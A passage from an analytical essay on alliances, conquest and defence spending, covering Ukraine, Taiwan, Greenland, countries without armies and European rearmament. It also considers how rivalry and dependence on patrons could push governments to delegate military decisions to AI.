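The same reasoning applies before a war. In the earlier model, rivalry pushes a government to delegate decisions to AI if *pL*, the expected yearly loss from lagging, is greater than *D*, the expected harm from trusting AI. A president who is overthrown could lose everything, even though the loss to the country may be moderate. Much of *D* would fall on other people, perhaps years after he had left office. A leader might therefore accept risks from AI that are not worth taking for the country.

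The foreign part of *p* is still small for most leaders. At the rates since 1945, a leader who governs for ten years has roughly a 2 to 4 percent chance of being removed by a foreign power, though the risk is much higher for one a great power has already targeted. The danger from inside the country is usually greater. Djuve and colleagues found that coups were the most common way for regimes to end between 1789 and 2016. Many rulers who fear a coup keep their armies divided and badly coordinated, as Saddam did. This protects the rulers from their own generals but makes their armies easier for a foreign army to defeat.

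## Can allies and patrons replace a state's own military strength?

A government that can't afford a strong army, or fears its own generals too much to build one, can rely on another state to fight for it. Kuwait regained its independence this way in 1991. If such help is dependable, a state can fall far behind its rivals and suffer little, as long as its protector keeps up with them.

In 1991 the American political scientist James Morrow described how weak states trade autonomy, the freedom to set their own policies, for protection. Two states of similar strength can each make the other safer, but a weak state adds little to a strong one's safety, so it gives up autonomy instead. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, give the example of a weak state that signs an alliance treaty and cedes control over its foreign policy. Most clients give up less.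 They might host foreign bases or drop a quarrel that the patron dislikes.

A client that formally hands over all its foreign policy dies by Fazal's definition, as Korea did in 1905. In *Regional hierarchy* (2009), the political scientist David Lake places all these relationships on one scale, from full independence through protectorates to empire. He argues that clients often accept a patron's authority as legitimate because the patron maintains an order they value.

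### How much clients save

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake measured a country's dependence on the United States for security in two ways: by how many American troops it hosts for its size, and by how few allies it has that aren't also American allies. Countries that depended more on the United States for security spent a smaller share of their income on defence. Economic dependence made no such difference. Lake's 2007 article, which concluded that "subordination pays", reached the same result.

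*Rules and Enforcement*, a set of course notes that reanalyses the 2007 data, finds that defence spending as a share of income was about 77 percent lower in a country one point higher on the security index than in a similar country, with a 95 percent range of 38 to 91 percent. Most countries score close to zero, so a whole point is a very large gap. A difference of a tenth of a point goes with a share about 14 percent lower.

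In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016) studied defence pacts with any country between 1950 and 2001 and found that the savings depend on whether the ally is a democracy. A state with a democratic ally spent about 5 percent less on its military in the first year than a state without one. Each year's budget starts from the last, so the cuts add up, and after twenty years the state spent 39 percent less than a state with no allies. States without a defence pact spent an average of 3.5 percent of their output on the military, so a 39 percent cut would save them about 1.4 percent of output a year.

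States with non-democratic allies spent slightly more on defence. DiGiuseppe and Poast argue that democracies keep their promises more reliably, partly because a legislature that has ratified a defence pact makes it hard for a later leader to drop it. But democracies also choose their allies carefully, and may avoid the countries in most danger. DiGiuseppe and Poast tried to correct for this, and the result held.

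NATO is a partial exception. Earlier work by Allen and colleagues found that most countries spend less on defense when they host more American troops, but that NATO members spend more. Danger may explain some of this, since countries near a likely attacker apparently don't rely entirely on their patron. *Trust and Threat* (Widjaja 2019), an undergraduate thesis on NATO and European Union countries, found that those closer to Moscow spent more, while those that voted more like the United States at the United Nations spent less.

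These studies are better evidence that clients save money than that they lose autonomy. Allen and colleagues measure how much autonomy a client has given up by how little it spends on defence, but a country could spend little because it feels safe and still ignore most of what Washington wants. Clients' behaviour is more direct evidence. Lake finds that they tend to follow their patron into its wars, as nearly all Latin American states followed the United States into both world wars, though many sent no forces. The re-run of his data also suggests that patrons restrain their clients. The least dependent countries had up to an 8 percent chance of starting a military dispute in a given year, compared with under 1 percent for the most dependent.

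### Do alliances prevent attacks?

A state can sensibly save money on its army only if its alliance deters attack. Researchers disagreed for decades about whether alliances do this, partly because they treated all alliances alike. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset corrected that by recording what each treaty requires of its members. Of its 648 agreements, 217 require only that the allies consult each other.

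Leeds (2003) argues in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* that alliances matter because a possible attacker can use them to judge who else is likely to join the fight. An attack is less likely when other states have promised to defend the target, and more likely when they have promised to help the attacker or stay out of its way.

Later work has challenged the first of these results. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argue that defensive alliances provoke conflict because a rival sees the new pact as a threat, while Leeds and Johnson maintain that they deter it. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* re-analyses both sets of data and finds some support for each view. Alliances seem to provoke conflict only between potential opponents with no recent history of conflict or alliances. Where there is such a history, alliances deter conflict. This is fairly good news for states in danger,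 since those seeking protection usually have an enemy already.

Several explanations could reconcile Leeds's result with Fazal's finding that allies made no significant difference to a state's risk of violent death. Most of the disputes Leeds studied did not threaten any state's survival, so an alliance could prevent many of them without saving many states. Threatened states also try harder to find allies and build armies, which makes both look less useful than they are. And some allies failed to protect their partners. France had a treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1938 but pressed it to give Germany its border region, and Germany took the rest of the Czech lands six months later. Britain and France declared war on Germany for invading Poland in 1939 but did almost nothing to stop the conquest.

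### Protectors save countries more often than borders

Even a loyal protector may not think a small piece of land is worth a war. Altman found that outsiders fired a shot for the victim in only 5 of 63 initial attempts to take part of a state since 1945, or 8 percent. They intervened far more often when the attacker wanted the whole country, sending large armies in two of the four clearest cases (South Korea and Kuwait). If outsiders were equally likely to step in for both kinds of victim, a gap this wide would appear only about one time in twenty, though four cases is a very small sample.

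The 8 percent figure understates how much help victims get, because it counts only firing a shot as help and leaves out weapons and intelligence. Britain fought alone in the Falklands, but the United States gave it missiles, fuel and intelligence. (The NATO treaty didn't oblige any ally to help, because it doesn't cover territory that far south.) In other cases the victim itself didn't fight for its reef or border post, and an ally is very unlikely to start a war over territory that the owner didn't defend.

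In the earlier model, let *g* be the chance that a protector steps in and saves the client. The expected yearly loss from lagging then falls from *pL* to (1 − *g*)*pL*. If intervention always worked, these cases would put *g* at very roughly a half for a whole country and below a tenth for border land. A protector therefore reduces the risk of losing the whole country much more than the risk of losing an island. For example, the Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951. In 2012, Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. American diplomats tried to arrange a withdrawal, but the American navy didn't force one.

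Treaties also don't reliably predict which countries get rescued. No treaty obliged the United States to defend South Korea in 1950 or Kuwait in 1990, but it fought for both. A regional defence treaty covered South Vietnam, and President Nixon had promised in private letters to respond forcefully if the North broke the 1973 peace agreement. But by 1975 Nixon had resigned and Congress had banned American combat in Indochina, and no country intervened to save South Vietnam.

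Treaties can still deter attacks. An attacker that believes an ally will honor a treaty stays away, so the attacks that happen are mostly on countries whose protection looks doubtful. North Korea has not invaded South Korea again since the United States signed a defense treaty with the South in 1953 and kept troops there.

### What the patron can take away

South Vietnam lost its protector because American politics changed, and a client can do very little about that. A patron can also use its help as leverage. On 3 March 2025, three days after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky in the White House, the United States stopped sending military aid to Ukraine. It soon also stopped sharing intelligence and cut Ukraine's access to the commercial satellite images it had been providing. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the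 United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing the same day.

A client can do without new arms for longer than it can do without intelligence. Ukraine had stocks of shells and missiles that could last for weeks, but it couldn't stockpile intelligence, because a warning about a bomber is useless a day later. Within days of the pause, Ukraine had less information for choosing distant targets and less warning of attacks. During the same fortnight, Russia also recaptured Sudzha, the main town that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. But Russian and North Korean troops had been closing in on the town for weeks, so the pause may only have hastened its loss.

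The United States got a concession from Ukraine in eight days. This doesn't fit easily with an older economic theory of alliances by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, which Widjaja summarises. They thought small allies could spend little on defence because their strong ally can't credibly threaten to leave them undefended. That may hold for NATO members, whose conquest would be a disaster for the United States too. But Ukraine had no alliance treaty with the United States, which carried out its threat.

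Patrons can also lose from this. Lake warns that if the United States squanders its influence for short-term gains, its allies may stop following it, make side deals with China, or even build nuclear weapons. A client that could no longer rely on the alliance would have to pay to rebuild an army it had let shrink for years, and rebuilding would take a long time.

### Importing military AI

A client can buy AI from its patron much as it buys aircraft. In 2025, for example, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines satellite images and other data to help officers follow a battle and find targets. Most NATO members couldn't have built anything similar soon. So they lag in making military AI but not necessarily in having it, and they can use whatever they have against an invader.

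The client's safety then depends partly on how quickly the supplier could take the system away.

| How the client gets its AI | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| A service that runs on the supplier's computers | It stops at once |
| Licensed software on the client's own computers | It may keep working, but without updates |
| A model whose files anyone can download | It keeps working, but the client has to adapt and maintain it |
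| A model built at home | It keeps working, though new chips may have to come from abroad |

The first arrangement resembles intelligence sharing, since the client can't stockpile what it receives. The supplier may also be a company with its own views about how customers should use its products. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Israeli unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere by then, so the effect was probably small. A poorer country with only one willing supplier would have had more trouble.

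Some governments want "sovereign AI" for this reason, meaning AI that they build themselves or at least run on their own computers under their own laws. France's armed forces ministry, for example, has signed an agreement with Mistral, a French company. This is the old choice between arms and allies. A country that insists on its own AI keeps more autonomy, but it pays more and may end up with a worse system. If the system is much worse, the country falls behind militarily.

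A state with a reliable patron should feel less pressure to delegate military decisions to AI, because it risks less by falling behind. It could keep officers in charge of every strike and accept a slower army. But a patron whose own forces use AI to choose targets faster than people can may want its allies to connect to the same system, since an ally that stops to check each target would slow everyone down. Countries that have followed a patron into wars they had no stake in might also delegate to AI to keep their patron's protection, even if no rival had threatened them.

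Imported AI also raises *D*, the harm a government should expect from delegating. Its officers have to trust both a system whose training they probably can't inspect and a foreign supplier that could change the system's behavior in an update.

As patrons, the United States and China have no stronger state to protect them, so they bear the full penalty for falling behind, however large or small it is. If their clients use the same systems, the rivalry between the two could determine how much dozens of other armies delegate to AI.

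## Could wars of conquest become common again?

If states keep dying violently at the rate seen since 1945, two or three will do so in the next fifty years, compared with nearly sixty at the rate before 1946. We can't tell from past rates which to expect, because scholars disagree about what caused the decline, and some of the proposed causes, such as American support for existing borders, are weakening.

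Schultz describes three ways conquest could spread again. Aggressive states could grow stronger by taking land, attackers could stop believing that anyone will defend their victims, or the rule against conquest could lose its force. He calls these the power, credibility and normative channels.

### Power

A conqueror gains people, resources and better positions, which can help it conquer again. Other states may join in to take land, as Hungary and Italy did alongside Germany. Rivals may also seize territory to keep it from the conqueror, which is how Schultz explains the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states in 1940. Conquest spreads in these ways only if the conqueror has large aims, because a government that wanted only one province may stop after taking it.

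Schultz sees the greatest present danger in Russia, whose president has questioned the legitimacy of the states that emerged from the Soviet Union. He is less sure about China. It has dangerous claims against Taiwan and India and in the South China Sea, but it has settled its borders with many more neighbours.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine from three sides on 24 February 2022. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that Russia had planned to overrun the country in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Paratroopers landed at an airfield just outside Kyiv on the first day but couldn't secure it for reinforcements. Russian forces had left the north by early April, but they did better in the south, where they advanced from Crimea.

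On 30 September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, though it didn't fully control any of them. Six weeks later its troops abandoned the city of Kherson. Russia now occupies 19 percent of Ukraine, according to an AFP analysis reported in ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026). It held about 7 percent before the invasion and took most of the rest in the first weeks.

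The front has barely moved in 2026. Russia seized about 4,800 square kilometres in 2025, its largest annual gain since 2022 but less than 1 percent of Ukraine (Pape 2026, *Why 2026 Proves Russia Can’t Win on the Battlefield in 2027*). By early November 2026, it had gained only about 120 square kilometres that year (15min, *Vos 120 kv. kilometrų nuo metų pradžios*). In October, it lost more land than it took (Cole 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). For November, AFP found a Russian gain of under 20 square kilometres, while Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reported a net loss.

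Ukraine's defence ministry put Russian losses at 68,104 in November and 1,658,374 since the invasion began, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026). The ministry has a reason to report high losses and doesn't separate the dead from the wounded. But a Western assessment in i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) gives a similar figure for November and projects 500,000 for the year. That annual total would mean more than 3,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded for every square kilometre gained.

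Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, after a nine-month pause in direct talks. Russia demanded all of Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions), including land it hasn't captured, and that NATO withdraw to its 1997 positions (Lippold, 2026, *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?*). Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. Russia's negotiators claimed they had no mandate even to discuss ending strikes on Ukraine's power grid (Dixon and Beznosiuk, 2026, *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*). European governments have since proposed a format for talks that includes a working group on territory. But on 7 December the Kremlin said no new talks had been agreed for the rest of the year (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year*).

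### The odds of conquering a large country

Russia would need about a century to take the rest of Ukraine at its 2025 pace, and more than three thousand years at its 2026 pace. These estimates hold only if Ukraine's army keeps fighting, and armies can collapse suddenly, as South Vietnam's did in 1975.

If Russia meant to annex all of Ukraine, its invasion was one of five clear attempts since 1945 to take over an entire state. Only North Vietnam's succeeded permanently. Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. How hard a country is to conquer also varies greatly. Ukraine had about 40 million people, eight years to prepare after losing Crimea, and a steady supply of foreign weapons. A small country without these advantages could still fall in days, as Kuwait did.

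So far, the war in Ukraine has worked against Schultz's power channel. Russia has lost more than eight times as many soldiers as it invaded with, and much of the land it took is in ruins. No other state has used the war to take Ukrainian land. North Korea sent troops and Belarus let Russia invade from its territory, but neither has claimed any.

Heavy losses can't deter an attacker who doesn't foresee them, and Russia evidently expected a short campaign. Suppose ten governments in each decade seriously consider conquering a neighbour, and one in twenty invades because it badly underestimates its losses. There would be an invasion about every twenty years even if conquest never benefited the attacker. Other governments can learn from Russia's experience, but they may decide that their target would be easier to conquer.

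Ukraine has survived, but its own dead and wounded also number in the hundreds of thousands, and millions of its people have fled abroad. In the earlier model of rivalry, *L*, the loss that a rival inflicts, can therefore be enormous even when the state survives and keeps most of its territory. Counts of state deaths and of land lost miss most of this harm.

### Credibility

Outside support deters an attack only if the attacker expects it. Schultz cites research by David Carter and Scott Abramson, who found that states make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weakened or distracted.

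The United States has given potential attackers some reason to doubt that it will protect other states. It briefly suspended aid to Ukraine in March 2025, and an American draft peace plan that November would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice. But governments don't simply assume that a protector will behave the same way everywhere. Schultz notes that reluctance to help Ukraine doesn't imply that the United States would abandon Guyana, two-thirds of which Venezuela claims. If the United States moved forces from Europe to East Asia, it might even deter China better.

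The United States has also made territorial demands. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out using military force to take Greenland or the Panama Canal, and said he would use "economic force" to absorb Canada. That April, Panama agreed to let American troops train at sites near the canal but insisted that it kept its sovereignty. Neither Panama nor Canada has given up any territory.

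Trump pressed hardest over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. Early in 2026 he threatened European allies with tariffs until the United States got control of it, and suggested he might leave NATO. On 22 September he signed a security agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland that stops short of a takeover (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). Trump said the agreement gave the United States "permanent control" over the island's security. Denmark and Greenland said they had ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty*, 2026).

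It isn't clear how much the threats achieved, because a 1951 treaty already allowed the United States to run bases in Greenland. By Altman's definition this wasn't a conquest attempt, since the United States used no force. The case is still worrying for a state that lags militarily, because Trump used an ally's weakness to justify a claim to its territory, arguing that Denmark couldn't be relied on to protect the island. The claim also reopened a question the United States had settled in 1916, when it accepted Danish control of all of Greenland.

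### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for another attempt to conquer an entire state. China claims the island, which has about 23 million people, but the People's Republic has never governed it. Taiwan is on both the Correlates of War and Gleditsch-Ward lists of states, so a Chinese conquest would count as a violent state death. Only about a dozen governments recognise Taiwan, which fits the earlier pattern of attackers choosing states whose right to exist was already in dispute.

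American intelligence officials have said that Xi Jinping told his armed forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, which is different from deciding to invade. Chinese forces held large exercises around the island in April and December 2025. American law commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons, but the United States has left open whether it would fight.

Holding Taiwan would probably be easier for China than reaching it. At the standard ratio of 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, an occupation would need about 460,000 troops, and China has about two million. But an invasion force would first have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, possibly under attack from the American navy. This makes *W*, the cost of winning, a much bigger obstacle than *H*, the cost of holding the island.

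Schultz thinks a war over Taiwan would gravely threaten international security but not necessarily other borders, because the dispute is old and has its own history. Schultz seems right that the war wouldn't necessarily set a precedent for changing other borders by force. But if the United States stood aside, its other partners in Asia would have good reason to wonder whether it would protect them.

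### The rule itself

When a powerful state breaks a rule, other states may stop obeying it or defend it more firmly. Schultz cites work showing that norms sometimes become stronger after violations. But he also cites Ingrid Brunk and Monica Hakimi, who expect the rule to erode this time because the challengers are powerful and the United States has damaged its standing as a defender of the rule.

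The response to Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions was strong at first. In October 2022, 143 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn it, and five voted against. Only a few countries, including North Korea and Nicaragua, recognise the regions as Russian. But in February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity, which passed with 93 votes. The two resolutions differed, so the fall from 143 votes to 93 is not a precise measure of lost support, but the American vote was a clear change of policy.

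There is also some evidence that one conquest can make another seem more acceptable. In a survey experiment that Schultz describes, Chinese respondents prompted to think about Russia's invasion were more likely to call force against Taiwan morally justified. The experiment measured public opinion, and Chinese leaders may decide on quite different grounds.

Fazal warned in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that a peace deal in Ukraine could normalise land grabs. Much would depend on its terms. Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Ukraine is ready to stop fighting along the present front without recognising Russia's annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). Such a ceasefire would preserve Ukraine's legal claim, as non-recognition did for the Baltic states. A treaty transferring the land would damage the rule against conquest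 more, particularly if it included towns that Russia had failed to capture.

In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro worry that American threats could help end the whole ban on force and bring back the older order, in which states could lawfully take what they were strong enough to win. The threats are evidence for this view, but outcomes so far don't support it. Greenland is still Danish, and nearly every government still rejects Russia's claim to the land it has seized.

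### Why old borders rarely reopen

Schultz's data suggest that few governments are waiting for a chance to take their neighbours' land, although the pessimists' forecast assumes that many are. In 2025, 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states had either never had a territorial dispute or had settled their last one at least twenty years earlier. Another 6 percent had settled their last dispute less than twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs had an active dispute involving recent force or threats.

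A return to the old rate of violent state deaths would mean more than one each year. If all of them came from those 24 pairs, each pair would need about a 5 percent chance of producing one each year. Most of these disputes have lasted for decades without destroying a state. A return to the old rate would therefore almost certainly require many borders that are now quiet to become disputed again.

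Schultz finds that challenges to a settled border become extremely rare after two decades of peace. When a border is settled, people know which state will police them, tax them and hear their court cases. Companies invest on both sides because they expect the border to stay put, so both governments would risk losing trade by challenging it. Some people move or assimilate, and sometimes one state has expelled a minority, so nationalists have fewer people across the border to reclaim.

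Some regions have also kept their borders stable without much outside help. No settled border in Latin America came back into dispute even during the Second World War. The African governments' agreement to keep colonial borders didn't depend on American enforcement.

The passage of time may do less to secure borders than the figures suggest, because borders that nobody wants to move are the most likely to last. Even a border that has been accepted for years can be violated. Russia accepted Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty, then took Crimea 17 years later when Ukraine's government collapsed. Schultz calls such dormant desires for territory the cases of greatest concern.

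### What a return would look like

Several kinds of event were common before 1945 and would be warning signs if they became common again.

| Warning sign | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A victor annexes a whole state after defeating it | No case since Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 |
| Governments claim land across long-settled borders | Russia took Crimea by force; the United States sought Greenland by threats |
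| Other states use a great-power war to take land | Azerbaijan seized Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, but the land was legally its own |
| Many governments recognise a conquest | Only a few recognise Russia's annexations |

Actual state deaths would be stronger evidence that conquest is becoming common again. At the rate since 1945, counting Afghanistan and Iraq, there is only about a 3 percent chance of three or more violent state deaths in a given decade. That figure assumes the deaths are independent, so it wouldn't apply if all three happened in one war, but most state deaths between 1938 and 1945 also happened in one war. Ten years without a death would be much less informative, because state deaths came in only four waves in the 130 years before 1946. At that rate, any given decade had a nearly three in four chance of passing without a new wave.

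## Do states that are safe from conquest stop keeping up militarily?

Many governments have neglected their armies, and about twenty have no army at all. This suggests that the low death rate of states since 1945 reflects the safety of weak states, because neglect would be rare if fear of conquest were keeping nearly every army strong.

### Mobutu's army

The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that the rule against taking territory allows weak states to stay weak. A ruler who neglected the army and the tax system used to risk losing the country to a neighbour. Atzili calls fixed borders "insurance" against that loss in a discussion of his book (Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5*). Building a state is expensive and makes enemies, so leaders often avoid it if they can.

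The book grew out of Atzili's dissertation, *Border fixity*, which compared two states from before the rule took hold (Brandenburg-Prussia and Argentina) with two from after it (Lebanon and Congo). All four started weak. Brandenburg-Prussia faced neighbours who could take its land, and between 1640 and 1740 it built an army and bureaucracy far stronger than its size would suggest. Foreign troops repeatedly entered Lebanon and Congo but annexed nothing, and both states stayed weak. The book adds Israel, which built a strong state after 1945 while its neighbours rejected its right to exist.

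Congo, which Mobutu Sese Seko renamed Zaire, is the most striking case. Thom (1999), in *Congo-Zaire's 1996-97 Civil War in the Context of Evolving Patterns*, ranks its armed forces among the worst in the world, although on paper they had 50,000 to 60,000 people, along with tanks and artillery. Mobutu wanted soldiers who could crush his opponents but were too weak to overthrow him. Instructors from seven countries trained the main units, but each time the improvement soon wore off. When rebels invaded from Angola in 1977 and 1978, Mobutu called on foreign allies.

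In October 1996 about 2,500 rebels, with Rwandan support, attacked eastern Zaire. Zaire had some 3,500 soldiers near that part of the border, of whom only about 2,000 were effective. The rebels took the capital the following May. *The Collapse of Zaire* describes an unpaid, demoralised army that had lived by extortion and looting, and notes that the Mobutist state collapsed but the country did not. Fixed borders had protected the country without keeping Mobutu in power, and he died in exile four months after the capital fell.

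Mobutu had taken power in a coup himself, and his fear of his own officers might have kept the army weak even if a neighbour had wanted his land. Fixed borders made a weak army much less risky, but it's hard to tell how much they mattered. Cameron Thies, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks Atzili's cases also show that leadership matters. Poland-Lithuania, for example, was in as much danger as Brandenburg-Prussia, but its nobles blocked reform until its neighbours divided up the country.

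Atzili's own example of Tanzania is another reason for caution. Tanzania had the same protection from conquest as Zaire, and Rwandan refugees fled to both countries in 1994. Tanzania's army and police kept the refugee camps mostly free of weapons, while armed groups took over the camps in Zaire and raided Rwanda from them. Evidently, states that are safe from conquest can neglect their militaries, but not all of them do.

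### Weak armies in Africa and Latin America

Jeffrey Herbst had made a similar argument about Africa in "War and the State in Africa" (1990). He wrote that war in Europe forced rulers to collect taxes efficiently and gave their subjects a common enemy. England's revenue rose sharply six times between 1688 and 1815, each time at the start of a war. African governments never faced this pressure, because no African border had changed against a state's will since independence. They relied on easily collected taxes such as tariffs, which brought in 20.5 percent of their revenue, compared with 1.3 percent in industrialised countries. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), Herbst added that rulers could leave thinly populated regions almost ungoverned without losing them to a neighbour.

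But Herbst's figures also show that the average African government spent 2.5 percent of national output on defence in the mid-1980s. That is about twice the share Germany spent in 2014. These governments had little fear of conquest but still paid for soldiers, often to protect themselves from their own people or from other soldiers. Safety seems to have weakened their ability to fight a neighbour more than it reduced their military budgets.

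African states could also grow stronger without a threat of conquest. *Fiscal State in Africa* finds that their capacity to raise revenue grew quickly during the waves of democratisation in the 1960s and 2000s, when their borders were secure.

Some nineteenth-century Latin American states, by contrast, had small armies even though conquest was a real danger. *Making the State*, a chapter of Centeno's *Blood and Debt*, reports that Colombia's army had 511 men in 1858 and Venezuela's had about 1,000 in the 1830s. Chile and Brazil fought major wars, but neither ever raised half as much revenue per person as Britain.

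Miguel Centeno argues that war strengthens a state only if it already has officials who can collect taxes and an elite willing to pay them. Governments without these borrowed or printed money to fight, and ended up with debts instead of stronger institutions. In a later summary, *The Peaceful Century*, he describes a circle in which weak states were too busy with internal conflicts to fight each other much, and the lack of large wars helped keep them weak. Their armies mostly watched for enemies at home. A small army can therefore mean that a government feels safe, or that it feels threatened and can't afford a bigger one.

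Douglas Gibler's work helps to separate these possibilities because he looks at threats to territory as well as actual wars. In *Territorial threats, standing armies, and state repression* (2012), he argues that such threats lead to substantial increases in army personnel, since holding land takes soldiers. Once the danger has passed, leaders can use the extra troops against their opponents at home, which gives them a reason to keep the troops. Armies may therefore grow quickly under threat and shrink slowly afterwards. Gibler expects settled borders to bring smaller armies and more democracy in the long run.

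### Twenty countries without an army

Twenty members of the United Nations have no standing army, or about one in ten:

- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Costa Rica, Panama, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines
- **Europe:** Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Monaco
- **The Pacific:** Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu
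- **The Indian Ocean:** Mauritius

Some of them have armed police or a coastguard, and several have a larger country that has promised to defend them.

None of these countries without armies has died since 1945. Together they have about 1,050 state-years, counting each from 1945 or from when it became independent or gave up its army, if that was later. At the rate of violent death before 1946, we would expect about six deaths, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 500. At the rate since 1945, we would expect fewer than one, so we can't tell from this record whether these countries are safer or less safe than modern states with armies. All four states that have died violently since 1945, counting Afghanistan and Iraq, had armies.

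Most of the twenty are poor guides to what would happen to a larger country. Seventeen have fewer than a million people, and many are remote islands. Governments are also more likely to give up an army if they already feel safe. Grenada and Panama are partial exceptions, because they abolished their armies after the United States invaded.

Costa Rica is the most informative case because it has about 5 million people and a neighbour that has used force against it. It abolished its army in 1948. In 1955 exiles invaded from Nicaragua with the support of its ruler, Anastasio Somoza. The invasion failed after the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. In 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers occupied a small wetland on the border. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2015 that the land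 was Costa Rican, and Costa Rica got it back without a war.

### Europe's long holiday

European defence spending is a better test, because the danger fell and then returned within a generation. NATO's European members spent about 3 percent of their output on defence in the late 1980s. By 2014, European members and Canada together spent 1.4 percent.

Armies shrank too. West Germany had nearly half a million soldiers before reunification, and the united country had about 180,000 by 2015. Sweden removed its permanent garrison from Gotland, an island in the middle of the Baltic, in 2005. The Netherlands gave up its last tank battalions in 2011. Countries that felt less safe cut less. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, kept conscription, and Greece was still spending 2.2 percent of its output on defense in 2014, largely because of its disputes with Turkey.

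The table compares military spending in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, in 2021, the year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2025. The figures are NATO's, and those for 2025 are estimates from August of that year.

| Defence spending as a share of output | 2014 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Lithuania | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Estonia | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
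| Germany | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Spain | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Belgium | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The three countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus increased their military spending by an average of 2.4 percentage points between 2014 and 2025. Spain and Belgium increased theirs by about 1 point, almost all of it after 2021. Sweden returned troops to Gotland in 2016 and brought back conscription in 2017.

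Fear of conquest explains military spending in Poland and Lithuania much better than in Spain. NATO members agreed in 2014 to aim for 2 percent of GDP within a decade, and Spain, Belgium and Portugal all reached almost exactly that figure in 2025, under heavy pressure from the United States. A government afraid of invasion would be unlikely to stop so close to the minimum. In June 2025 the allies set a new target of 5 percent by 2035, including 3.5 points for core military spending. Spain said it could meet its commitments with much less.

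A country that cut military spending by 1 percent of output for 25 years saved a quarter of a year's output in total. That is worthwhile if the country sees danger coming in time to rebuild, or has allies who will hold off an attacker while it does. Ukraine had neither the warning nor the allies when it lost Crimea. Its acting defence minister said in March 2014 that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 infantry were ready to fight.

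### Spending without fear of conquest

No country has been able to conquer the United States for two centuries, yet it spends far more on its armed forces than any other country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it spent $997 billion in 2024, which was 37 percent of the world's military spending and about three times what China spent. Much of this money pays for the ability to fight far from home, on behalf of allies or to keep a rival from dominating Europe or Asia.

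American military spending still responds to dangers broader than conquest. It fell from about 6 percent of output in the mid-1980s to about 3 percent around 2000, as the Soviet threat disappeared, and rose again during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A great power can therefore face strong pressure to keep up militarily even if its survival isn't at stake.

States also spend on their militaries for reasons that have little to do with foreign danger. Thailand bought an aircraft carrier in the 1990s, though none of its neighbours had one. It retired the ship's jets in 2006 and has since used it mainly for helicopters, ceremonies and disaster relief. In 2012 the US Army told Congress that it didn't need more upgraded tanks for the time being. Congress paid for them anyway, partly to keep the Ohio tank factory open. In Zaire, Mobutu's best-equipped unit was a presidential division of about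 10,000 men, whose main job was to keep him in power.

Spending of this kind can make a state look as if it is keeping up when it isn't, so military budgets overstate how hard some governments are trying to match their rivals.

### How closely does effort follow danger?

William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett estimated in 2012 how military spending varies with the risk of conflict, using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They predicted each country's yearly chance of a fatal military clash with another state, then compared it with the country's military spending. A rise of one percentage point in that chance went with about 3 percent more spending. A country whose risk rose by ten points would spend about a third more.

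This response to the danger of fighting, which is much more common than conquest, is clear but not overwhelming. Few of these clashes threatened a state's survival. Governments would probably have kept spending on their armies because of the danger of fighting, even if they had been certain that nobody would ever conquer them.

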